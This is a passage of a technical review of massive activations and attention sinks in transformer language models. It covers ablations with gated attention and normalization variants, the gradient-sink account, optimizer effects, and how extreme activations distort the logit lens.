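If the quadratic amplifier caused massive activations, removing SwiGLU should prevent them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried three replacements for SwiGLU: a standard GeLU block, which has no product of two linear terms; a single linear layer; and additional attention blocks.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
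|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Large values formed in every version. The GeLU model reached almost the same maximum as the SwiGLU model, so the quadratic form describes how SwiGLU models produce a spike but isn't necessary for one. In the linear and attention-only models, the values accumulated over several layers and stayed smaller.

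The size of the attention heads strongly affected sinks. With 32 heads, reducing each head's width from 128 to 8 lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291. This also shrank the attention blocks and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3, so a second series of experiments kept the heads' combined width fixed at 4,096.

| Width of each head | Number of heads | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
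|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 256 | 16 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Wider heads still had more sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain that a wide head has enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the ordinary keys. The model with 512 narrow heads had few sinks even though its largest activation was above 1,000, so a large spike does not guarantee sinks in most heads.

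### Gated attention

Bondarenko's gated attention, which lets a head switch itself off, is a more direct way to make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested it at a much larger scale, in this form:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here *Y* is the output of the attention heads, *X* is the current token's normalized vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active per token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

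| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per channel of each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Learned but the same for every token | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Per channel, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

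The gate that could not go below 0.5 left both phenomena almost intact, although it had as many parameters as the most effective gate. The effect therefore depends on being able to shut off a head's output, which supports the view that the sink holds unused attention. Extra capacity is an unlikely explanation, since one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

Gating the values cut the largest activation by 88% but left nearly 30% of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations, which the normalization runs later showed in a different way. A value gate can make the first token's value vector small without a spike, which may be why the spikes shrank more than the sinks.

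Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 7-billion-parameter model. Using one gate per channel lowered the sink ratio to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, with perplexity at 10.0. A gate that depended only on the token's position left the sink ratio at 41.1% and the largest activation at 1,755, so a gate has to respond to the current context to replace a sink.

Gating also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate to 0.008 in a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20. At the higher rate, perplexity was 7.41 with sandwich norm and 7.33 with gating. According to the published version of the paper, the Qwen3-Next models use this gate.

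### Learning rate, β₂ and context length

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also varied the training settings of the pre-norm model. Adam's β₂ controls how far back its running average of squared gradients reaches, about 20 steps at the baseline value of 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.999.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learning rate 0.0003, β₂ 0.95 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
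| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| β₂ 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The largest activation rose with the learning rate at first and then fell, whereas He and colleagues had found that higher rates increased kurtosis. The lowest rates and a β₂ of 0.999 also produced worse models, so the smaller activations in those runs may reflect less learning. All these runs used AdamW, so they do not test whether an optimizer without preferred axes would have prevented the spikes.

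Doubling the training data halved the largest activation while the model improved and the sink ratio rose. Differences of about a factor of two between other runs are therefore hard to interpret. Sandwich norm and DynamicTanh made much larger changes, reducing the largest activation by factors of 7 and 25. Turning off weight decay raised it to 12,275.

The largest activations came from changing which positions counted towards the training loss. When the model was trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, out of a maximum of 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 and the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text, which matters most when the context is short. But they measured the sink ratio on passages of 64 tokens, and this model was never trained to make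 predictions at those positions. The low ratio may therefore be a poor guide to its attention in the long passages it was trained for.

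## 2026: are massive activations an artifact or a working part

Sandwich norm and DynamicTanh suppressed massive activations in 7-billion-parameter models without raising perplexity, which suggests that a language model does not need them. But setting four of them to zero in the trained LLaMA2-7B destroys its predictions. By 2026, researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from such results. Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks as a byproduct of pre-norm and the usual training recipe. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that extreme values serve a function that training depends on.

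### What each position predicts

If massive activations are an artifact, a design change should remove them without raising the loss, and they should not reappear elsewhere in the model. If they have a function, suppressing them should raise the loss or destabilize training, unless the model gets another way to perform that function. They might also reappear elsewhere in a model that still depends on them.

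Zeroing massive activations in a trained model cannot establish whether they are an artifact or a working part. Suppose an early block adds 3,000 to a coordinate and a late block subtracts 3,000. Zeroing the coordinate between those blocks leaves it at −3,000 after the subtraction and ruins the output, even if the large value did nothing useful in the intervening blocks.

This problem affects a function that Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose. A ReLU unit with weights *w* and bias *b* switches on or off where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and the distance from *x* to that boundary is

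$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A very large entry in *x* usually makes this distance large, so a small disturbance of the input switches fewer units. The team found that large activations and resistance to deliberate disturbances grew at about the same time during training in image and text networks.

They then zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M. The share of predictions that survived a small, deliberately harmful change to the token embeddings fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. But accuracy on undisturbed text also fell, from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%. A model this badly damaged might be easier to disturb for many reasons. Better evidence comes from models that train without the extreme values, or with a substitute for them.

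### Outliers that rescale the other coordinates

Qiu and Huang's team, based mainly at Alibaba's Qwen group, studied outlier dimensions as well as massive activations. They start from a limitation of RMSNorm. Without a gain, it gives every token's vector the same length, so a token with strong features and a token with weak ones reach the next block equally strongly. An outlier can change that. Let *a* be the outlier and *r* the combined length of all the other entries. After normalization, those other entries have length

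$$\sqrt d\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}$$

For 767 entries of size 1, *r* is 27.7. With no outlier, their length after normalization is also about 27.7. An outlier of 100 reduces it to 7.4. A model can therefore shrink all of a token's ordinary features by raising one coordinate.

An outlier with the same value at every token is also useful because it lets differences in the length of the ordinary entries carry through normalization. If the outlier *a* is always 100, doubling the ordinary entries' length *r* from 10 to 20 almost doubles their length after normalization. Without the outlier, their normalized length would not change.

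For this to work well, the outlier should set the scale but add little to the next block's input. The learned gains are consistent with this. In a Qwen-style model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most gains stayed near 1. The outliers that He and colleagues found in models without gains do not contradict this, because the weight matrix after the normalization layer can shrink a coordinate equally well.

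Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in 2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 120 billion tokens. Some of the models used gated attention, which removes most of the need for attention sinks.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | residual stream capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | residual stream capped at 100 or at 10 | training diverged | – |
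| Ordinary | sigmoid instead of SiLU in the feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Ordinary | DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The cap at 1,000 raised the loss by only 0.006, although the loss spiked often during training. The lower caps made training fail, as the functional view predicts. However, a hard cap normally also blocks the gradient of every value it cuts off, which may have caused some of the spikes and failures.

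The DynamicTanh result, a loss 0.25 above the baseline, conflicts with earlier results from Zhu and colleagues and Shangwen Sun's team, who found almost no drop in performance. Learning rates may explain the difference. In the Qwen experiments, the plain DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at a rate of 0.0005, while the RMSNorm models used 0.0043. Shangwen Sun's team used 0.0003 for both. RMSNorm's advantage may therefore be mainly that it allows higher learning rates.

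The learned scaling, called PreAffine, tests the rescaling idea more directly. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x)$$

If λ is 7 for some coordinate, a value of 100 there affects the scale as much as a value of 700 would in an ordinary model. The weights supply the extra magnitude, so the residual stream no longer has to hold the extreme value. Adding PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640. The loss improved by 0.003, a difference that another random seed might reverse, so shrinking the outlier did not noticeably hurt the model.

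In the larger model, PreAffine learned a multiplier of 7.19 for one coordinate, while the ordinary gain after normalization was 0.06. The layer first enlarges the coordinate so that it dominates the root mean square, then nearly erases it. This pattern is easier to explain if the coordinate sets the scale than if it carries information for the next block.

GatedNorm, the gate in the last row, does the rescaling explicitly by multiplying each normalized entry by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the same vector. The team also tried a version with a single number per token, which can only rescale the whole vector. This version reduced outliers by a similar amount but left the loss close to the baseline. Rescaling alone therefore seems enough to replace the outliers, and GatedNorm's lower loss probably comes from scaling each entry separately.

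GatedNorm also helped at larger scale. In models with 24.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. After rounding to 4 bits, the scores were 50.9 without it and 53.4 with it. PreAffine scored 49.8 at 4 bits, below the baseline, even though it had halved the largest activation in the stream. It had moved the outliers into the normalization layer instead of making them unnecessary.

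Qiu's team does not explain why rescaling helps training. Another group found a possible reason in the gradients, at least for the first token.

### How the first token collects gradients

In a pre-norm model, a spike of 3,000 and a spike of 300 give the next block almost the same input. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the size of the spike does matter in the backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first.

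An attention head's output at position *t* is a weighted average of the value vectors so far, $y_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$. Each value vector $v_s$ appears in the output at position *s* and at every later position, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

The attention weights that combine value vectors in the forward pass also scale the gradients sent back to them. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens gives half of its attention to the first token, and let $g_t$ be the gradient at token $t$'s attention output. If all the $g_t$ are the same vector $g$, the first token's value vector receives a gradient of $500g$. If they have the same length but unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about $0.5\sqrt{1000}\approx 16$ times as long as one of them. The other tokens share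 the remaining attention, so each receives a total weight of about 0.5 on average. Chen et al. call this concentration of gradient at the first token a gradient sink.

The value vector $v_s$ does not appear in the formula, so a sink token can have a tiny value vector and still receive a huge gradient. The first token's key also receives gradients from later tokens, but its query receives none, because the first token can attend only to itself and its attention weight is 1 whatever the query is.

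The gradient then passes back through the normalization layer. Let *u* be the gradient with respect to the layer's output and γ its vector of gains. Differentiating RMSNorm gives the gradient with respect to its input:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)(\gamma\odot u)$$

The bracket removes the part that points along *x*. Removing a part cannot make the gradient longer, so

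$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x}\right\rVert\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert u\rVert$$

In the earlier example, the vector with a spike of 3,000 has a root mean square of 108. With gains of 1, normalization shrinks its gradient at least 108-fold but leaves an ordinary token's gradient about the same size. A first token with this spike that receives 100 times the usual gradient would therefore pass a gradient of about ordinary size back to the residual stream.

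Measurements fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient at the normalized input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions, both in models they had trained and in released Qwen, Llama and GLM models. The gradient in the residual stream changed little across most attention blocks, because the tokens with the most amplified gradients also had the longest vectors.

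### Weakening the gradient without removing the sink

If large gradients at the first token lead to massive activations, reducing those gradients should shrink the activations even when the sink remains. Chen's team tested this with V-scale, which changes each value vector before the head averages it:

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

*C* is a learned positive number for each head. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is much larger than *C*, V-scale has almost no effect. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a tenth of *C*, V-scale multiplies the gradient along *v* by 0.26 and the gradient perpendicular to *v* by 0.09. Sink tokens usually have small value vectors, so V-scale mainly weakens their gradients. It does not act on the queries or keys.

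In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The token's vector became much shorter, but the attention sink remained. In a model with a billion parameters, the activations again became much smaller while the sink remained, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

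V-scale also shrinks small value vectors in the forward pass, which could have caused the change. The team therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale's effect only to the gradients. Massive activations fell by a similar amount, and strong sinks remained. This is the best causal evidence for the gradient account, because this model and the one without V-scale compute the same function given the same weights and differ only in how training updates those weights.

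The experiment shows that gradients through the value vectors help produce massive activations, but not that the activations arise to control those gradients. Gradient descent lowers the loss and has no separate objective of keeping gradients small.

The formula for RMSNorm suggests one way the control could arise without being a goal. The gradient it gives is always at right angles to *x*. A change δ in that direction makes the vector longer:

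$$\lVert x+\delta\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

If a token had large gradients, its vector *x* would grow quickly, then more slowly as its root mean square rose. This account is simplified, because training changes the weights rather than *x* directly, and some gradients bypass normalization through the residual stream.

### What an attention gate does to the gradient

A November 2026 analysis connects the gradient account to gated attention. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, showed that a gate on a head's output also acts in the backward pass. If $G_t$ holds the gate values at position *t* and $\delta_t$ is the gradient after the gate, then

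$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,(G_t\odot\delta_t)$$

If every gate value were 0.1, the first token would receive a tenth of the gradient even with the same attention weights. The team checked this in a trained one-billion-parameter Qwen model by recalculating the first token's value gradient without the gate, keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. The recalculated gradient was much larger across the layers.

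They also trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with the gate and one without.

| Measure | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67.4 |

This comparison cannot show which change reduced the activations, because the gate also weakens the sink, and a weaker sink receives less gradient. Chen's gradient-only run separates these effects better because the sink stayed strong.

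### Which coordinate grows, and how far

The gradient account concerns only the length of the first token's vector, so it cannot explain why particular coordinates become extreme. It also gives no upper limit on that length, since a longer vector always shrinks the gradient further.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos studied both questions in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026). They trained small models, mainly one with 51 million parameters, and examined checkpoints of the Pythia models.

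Which coordinates became largest depended on the random seed. In three Pythia-410M runs, the largest at the sink token were coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Their share of the token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. The team could not find what determines which of the early large coordinates stay large.

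They also tested whether gradient shrinkage depends on the largest coordinate or on the token's total size. In the 51-million-parameter model, they removed one large coordinate at a time and multiplied the size of the token's gradient by the token's root mean square. If the gradient is inversely proportional to the root mean square, this product should stay constant. It was 0.94 after they removed the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 after they removed other large coordinates. But removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so this test could hardly have revealed a different relationship.

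Another experiment supports the emphasis on total size more strongly. In one copy of the model, the team doubled the weights that write the massive activation. In a second copy, they enlarged the 16 largest coordinates until the root mean square had risen by the same amount. After 300 more training steps, the excess had shrunk by 73% in the first copy and 71% in the second. Training also rebuilt a massive activation after the team zeroed the weights that write it. This is not proof of a special function, since comparisons with coordinates of similar size gave no sign that training treated the largest one differently.

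### Weight decay and Adam

Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. To compare it with the growth that the loss encourages, McClendon and colleagues took the weights *w* that write to one coordinate and their gradient $g_w$, and calculated

$$G=-\frac{\langle w,g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The weights should grow if *G* exceeds λ and shrink if it does not. In Pythia-410M, *G* was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, far below the λ of 0.01, so by this measure they should have shrunk. After the team divided the gradients by their typical size, as Adam does, the average *G* rose above λ for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for random ones.

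This directly supports the earlier suggestion that Adam maintains outliers by enlarging their small gradients. However, the team estimated Adam's averages after training, using new text, so the numbers are not the exact forces from the original run.

They also continued training the 51-million-parameter model from a point near the peak of its activations. At a constant learning rate, the median activation at the sink token fell by 11% with weight decay and kept rising without it. The massive activation itself levelled off at the constant rate instead of falling, so this test applies more to the general scale of the activations than to the largest one.

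For the largest one, the team varied λ from 0.05 to 0.4 and found that its peak followed roughly

$$m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling weight decay halves the peak activation. This result is derived from a balance between decay and a growth force that weakens as the activation grows, and the exponent of that force is fitted to the data.

A simpler calculation gives the same exponent without fitting anything. Suppose Adam's step *u* is at right angles to *w*, so it neither directly strengthens nor weakens the weights. Ignoring a very small term, one update gives

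$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2\approx\lVert w_t\rVert^2-2\eta\lambda\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Growth stops when $\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\lambda)$. Adam's steps are roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so the final length of *w* is proportional to λ^(−1/2). Before weight decay has much effect, the length grows with the square root of time, as McClendon's team measured before the peak. The measured *G* suggests that the steps in Pythia also push the weights outward, so this explanation is incomplete. But if it is even partly right, the law describes weights under Adam in general and is not evidence that massive activations have a special role.

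In Shangwen Sun's 7-billion-parameter runs, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, which is the direction the formula predicts. The runs cannot test the exponent, because they include only one nonzero weight decay λ and the formula gives no finite peak when λ is zero. Removing weight decay also raised perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4 and cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 33.8%, so tripling the spike brought no benefit for sinks or predictions. The spike may exist because it serves a function, but much of its size seems to depend on the optimizer's settings.

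### A separate stream for the answer

The residual stream has to both hold intermediate results and carry the final output. If massive activations are a workaround for the conflict between these two roles, a model with a separate place for its output should not need them. Vemula (2026) tested this version of the artifact view in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, using a model with two streams.

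Blocks write to a working stream *D* and can erase parts of it. An answer stream *C* starts at zero and collects selected content after each block:

$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and *P* is a learned map that starts as the identity. Blocks can add to *C* but cannot overwrite it, and by the end of training the output matrix receives only *C*.

The table shows the results at 290 million parameters. To compute the outlier ratio, Vemula averaged each coordinate's absolute value over tokens and divided the largest of these averages by their median. The next column gives the top coordinate's size at the first token relative to its average over all tokens.

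| Stream | Outlier ratio | Concentration on first token | Layers with the same top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Pre-norm with QK-norm | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Answer stream, six times the penalty for adding content | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |
| Working stream of the two-stream model | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |

The answer stream still developed an outlier, concentrated on the first token. Discouraging the model from adding content to this stream made the concentration stronger. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations wherever it keeps its answer, which favours the view that they are a working part of the model.

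The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A concentration of 1.01 means the baseline's top coordinate was about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so it was an outlier dimension, not a massive activation. In the answer stream, a ratio of 7.0 and a concentration of 3.36 put the first-token value at very roughly 24 times the typical coordinate. That is far below the usual 1,000-fold threshold, and the baseline had no massive activation for the model to rebuild.

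The outlier may also have come directly from the working stream. Both streams had their largest values in coordinate 22, and *P* starts out copying *D* into *C*. The blocks still used softmax attention and normalized inputs, so whatever usually encourages outliers in the working stream was still present. The experiment shows that a separate answer stream does not prevent outliers, but it does not rule out the other artifact explanations. QK-norm lowered the ratio to 6.8 without clearly worsening perplexity, which is consistent with the artifact view.

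The models were also small, and each setting was run once. Perplexity was about 41 at 160 million parameters and about 56 at 290 million. A larger model should normally reach a lower perplexity, so the 290-million-parameter models had probably not trained enough for their size.

### Blocking one route

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, looked for rebuilding inside the blocks. In Llama and Qwen models, they found that the query and value matrices and the feed-forward input matrices give unusually small weights to the coordinates with massive activations. The blocks' output matrices can still write to those coordinates, so later blocks keep adding to a massive activation while responding only weakly to it, which the team calls read-blindness.

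The name overstates the effect. In the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for the value matrices corresponds to weights about 0.6 times the typical size, even in the layers where the effect was strongest, so a coordinate that enters the block at many times the usual size still has a large influence.

The team then trained versions of this model that could not develop small weights in the value matrix. Keeping the matrix orthogonal, which forces it to scale every input direction equally, weakened the massive activations but did not remove them. Instead, the feed-forward blocks and other parts became less responsive to the coordinates with massive activations. Perplexity was 14.24, compared with 14.21 for the ordinary model. Freezing the value matrix at a random orthogonal setting raised perplexity to 14.67, but this also prevented the matrix from learning.

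The functional view predicts this kind of compensation, but it is also consistent with an artifact that training doesn't correct. If later blocks can adapt their weights to a large coordinate, leaving it in the residual stream does little harm to the model.

### A real function with other ways to serve it

The two positions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The artifact side shows that a transformer can work without massive activations, and the functional side shows that they play a role in the models that have them. Both can be true if another mechanism does the same job in models without them.

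The capped models from the Qwen experiments show this most clearly. Capping the residual stream at 100 made training diverge with ordinary attention, but with gated attention the team could cap it at 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. Gated attention also helped the DynamicTanh model, lowering its loss from 2.216 to 2.041. Adding another gate after the tanh function lowered the loss to 1.969, only 0.018 above the comparable RMSNorm model.

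An architectural substitute seems to remove only the extreme values whose function it takes over. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each attention head a learned sink, much like the key biases of 2024, and Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. Qiu, Huang and their co-authors found no prominent massive activations in either model, and the largest value in Qwen3-Next was only 38.5. Both models still had outlier dimensions, such as coordinate 1572 in Qwen3-Next. The Qwen team argues that models use these dimensions to rescale a token's features before normalization, which neither a learned sink nor an attention gate lets them do.

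Sandwich norm is harder to fit into this account. It shrank massive activations without raising perplexity, but it doesn't give heads a way to switch off, and most of the sinks remained. On the gradient account, those sinks should still produce large gradients at the first token, and the much smaller spike should do less to shrink them. Chen's measurements cover only pre-norm models, so they don't show whether sandwich norm prevents these gradients from building up or whether training works despite them.

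## 2023 to 2026: how extreme activations distort the logit lens

Whether or not massive activations do useful work, they make a model's intermediate predictions harder to read. One tool for reading them is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. In an RMSNorm model, the logit it gives vocabulary token *v* after an intermediate layer is

$$z_v=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\sum_i W_{vi}\,g_i\,x_i$$

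where *x* is the token's vector after that layer, *g* the final gain and $W_{vi}$ an entry of the output matrix. Each coordinate contributes to the sum and also to the denominator that divides the whole sum.

### One massive activation in the lens

If coordinate *k* holds a massive activation, the logit splits into two parts:

$$z_v=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\sum_{i\neq k} W_{vi}\,g_i\,x_i\;+\;g_k W_{vk}\,\frac{x_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

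The first part contains the information from the ordinary coordinates. Suppose that at a root mean square of 1 these coordinates give the correct next token a 5-logit lead over a competitor, which makes it 148 times as likely. In the earlier vector of width 768, an entry of 3,000 raises the root mean square to 108. This reduces the lead to 0.046 logits, so the correct token is only 1.05 times as likely as the competitor.

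In the second part, $x_k/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is already at its limit of 27.7, so the contribution is about $27.7\,g_kW_{vk}$ for any text. With a gain of 1, a token with $W_{vk}=0.1$ scores 2.8 logits higher than a token with $W_{vk}=0$. This difference is 60 times the remaining content signal, so the lens ranks the same tokens highest in every text.

Values published by Mingjie Sun and colleagues for LLaMA2-7B give a root mean square of about 48 at the first token and 15 at the first period, compared with about 0.3 at an ordinary token if its entries are roughly normally distributed. The lens's normalization step divides by the root mean square, so it shrinks content about 160 times more at the first token and 50 times more at the first period than at an ordinary token.

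### When a small gain hides the spike

With a final gain of 0.01 for the spike's coordinate, the fixed advantage of 2.8 logits falls to 0.028, and the content can determine the ranking again. The top token may then be correct even though the probabilities are almost uniform. In an RMSNorm model, the denominator changes the probabilities but never the ranking. A final LayerNorm also adds a learned bias after the division. The division doesn't shrink this bias, so the tokens whose logits it raises can outrank those favoured by the shrunken content.

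Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found such a hidden spike in LLaMA2-13B. He merged the final gain into the output matrix and ranked directions in the residual stream by how strongly the matrix responds to them. An early feed-forward block gives the start-of-text token a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the 5% of directions with the weakest response. The vector adds little to the logits directly, but its length still increases the normalization denominator. The confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2 also increase the denominator by writing to directions with a weak response, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports similar neurons in LLaMA2-7B.

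At ordinary tokens this effect is small. The part of the vector in those weak directions was on average less than 0.75 times as long as the rest, which would lengthen the whole vector by at most about 25%. From around layer 13, the ratio rose considerably at tokens beyond the first position that also receive much attention.

### Outlier dimensions and changing directions

An outlier dimension distorts the lens differently. The table uses vectors of width 768 whose other entries all have size 1.

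| Extreme value | Root mean square | Content worth 5 logits without it | Fixed contribution to token *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | none |
| 20 at every token | 1.23 | 4.1 | $16.2\,g_kW_{vk}$ |
| 3,000 at one token | 108 | 0.05 | $27.7\,g_kW_{vk}$ |

The outlier dimension barely changes the denominator, but it pushes every position towards the same tokens.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, measured this push in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 contexts was among the top 1% of all values. In Pythia-12B, 36 outliers together add about 5 logits to common tokens such as "the", even where "the" is wrong. The other 5,084 coordinates must outweigh them for the model to predict another word. Setting the 36 outliers to zero lowered accuracy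 from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

Five of the eight models behaved this way. In Gemma 2 9B and OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the tokens they favour roughly cancelled out, so large activations alone do not show that a lens reading is biased.

In the last layer, this push is part of the model's real prediction. When applied after an earlier layer, the lens may show the push without the content that later outweighs it. It may also miss the push altogether, since most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. Part of that difference arises because the last-layer values were measured after the final normalization. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 52 unusually large gains in that normalization are on outlier coordinates.

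The logit lens can also be wrong when there are no extreme activations. If layer 10 represents "France" along one direction and the output matrix responds to "France" along another at right angles to it, the lens misses the word, even though later blocks may translate the first direction into the second.

### Why a prediction can seem to appear suddenly

For pre-norm models, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the logit lens as equivalent to zeroing the outputs of all later blocks. Those blocks include the ones that cancel massive activations near the end of the model. The lens therefore normalizes a vector that still contains massive activations, which the full model removes before its final normalization.

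Suppose the ordinary coordinates stay fixed from layer 5 onwards and favour the correct token by 5 logits. The lens shows an advantage of 0.05 logits while the spike is present and 5 logits after the cancelling block removes it. With only two candidate tokens, the correct token's probability rises from 51% to 99%, although no late block added evidence for it.

Sometimes a prediction appears suddenly in the logit lens because the model has only just written it. Cancedda found that at the start-of-text token of LLaMA2-13B, the last few layers first erase the long vector and then write the prediction. In other cases, the prediction was already there but the spike hid it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can remove the spike from a copy of an earlier vector and apply the lens to the copy, which will show the prediction if it was already there.

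### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these failures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. A fixed bias from outliers is unlikely to explain this, because the favoured token changes with the text.

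The logit lens's errors on GPT-Neo-2.7B are more consistent with a constant bias toward certain tokens. The team averaged the lens's probabilities for each vocabulary token over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages. They differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by 0.0068 bits. But the team did not measure how much of the lens's bias came from outliers.

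They also noted that outlier dimensions are spread unevenly over layers, so a lens built for the last layer may meet values it does not expect. To compare layers, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each one and measured the similarity of two such matrices *A* and *B* as

$$\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}}$$

In Pythia-12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate this similarity measure. When they are removed, similarity declines smoothly with the distance between layers, so the outliers don't account for all the change in direction.

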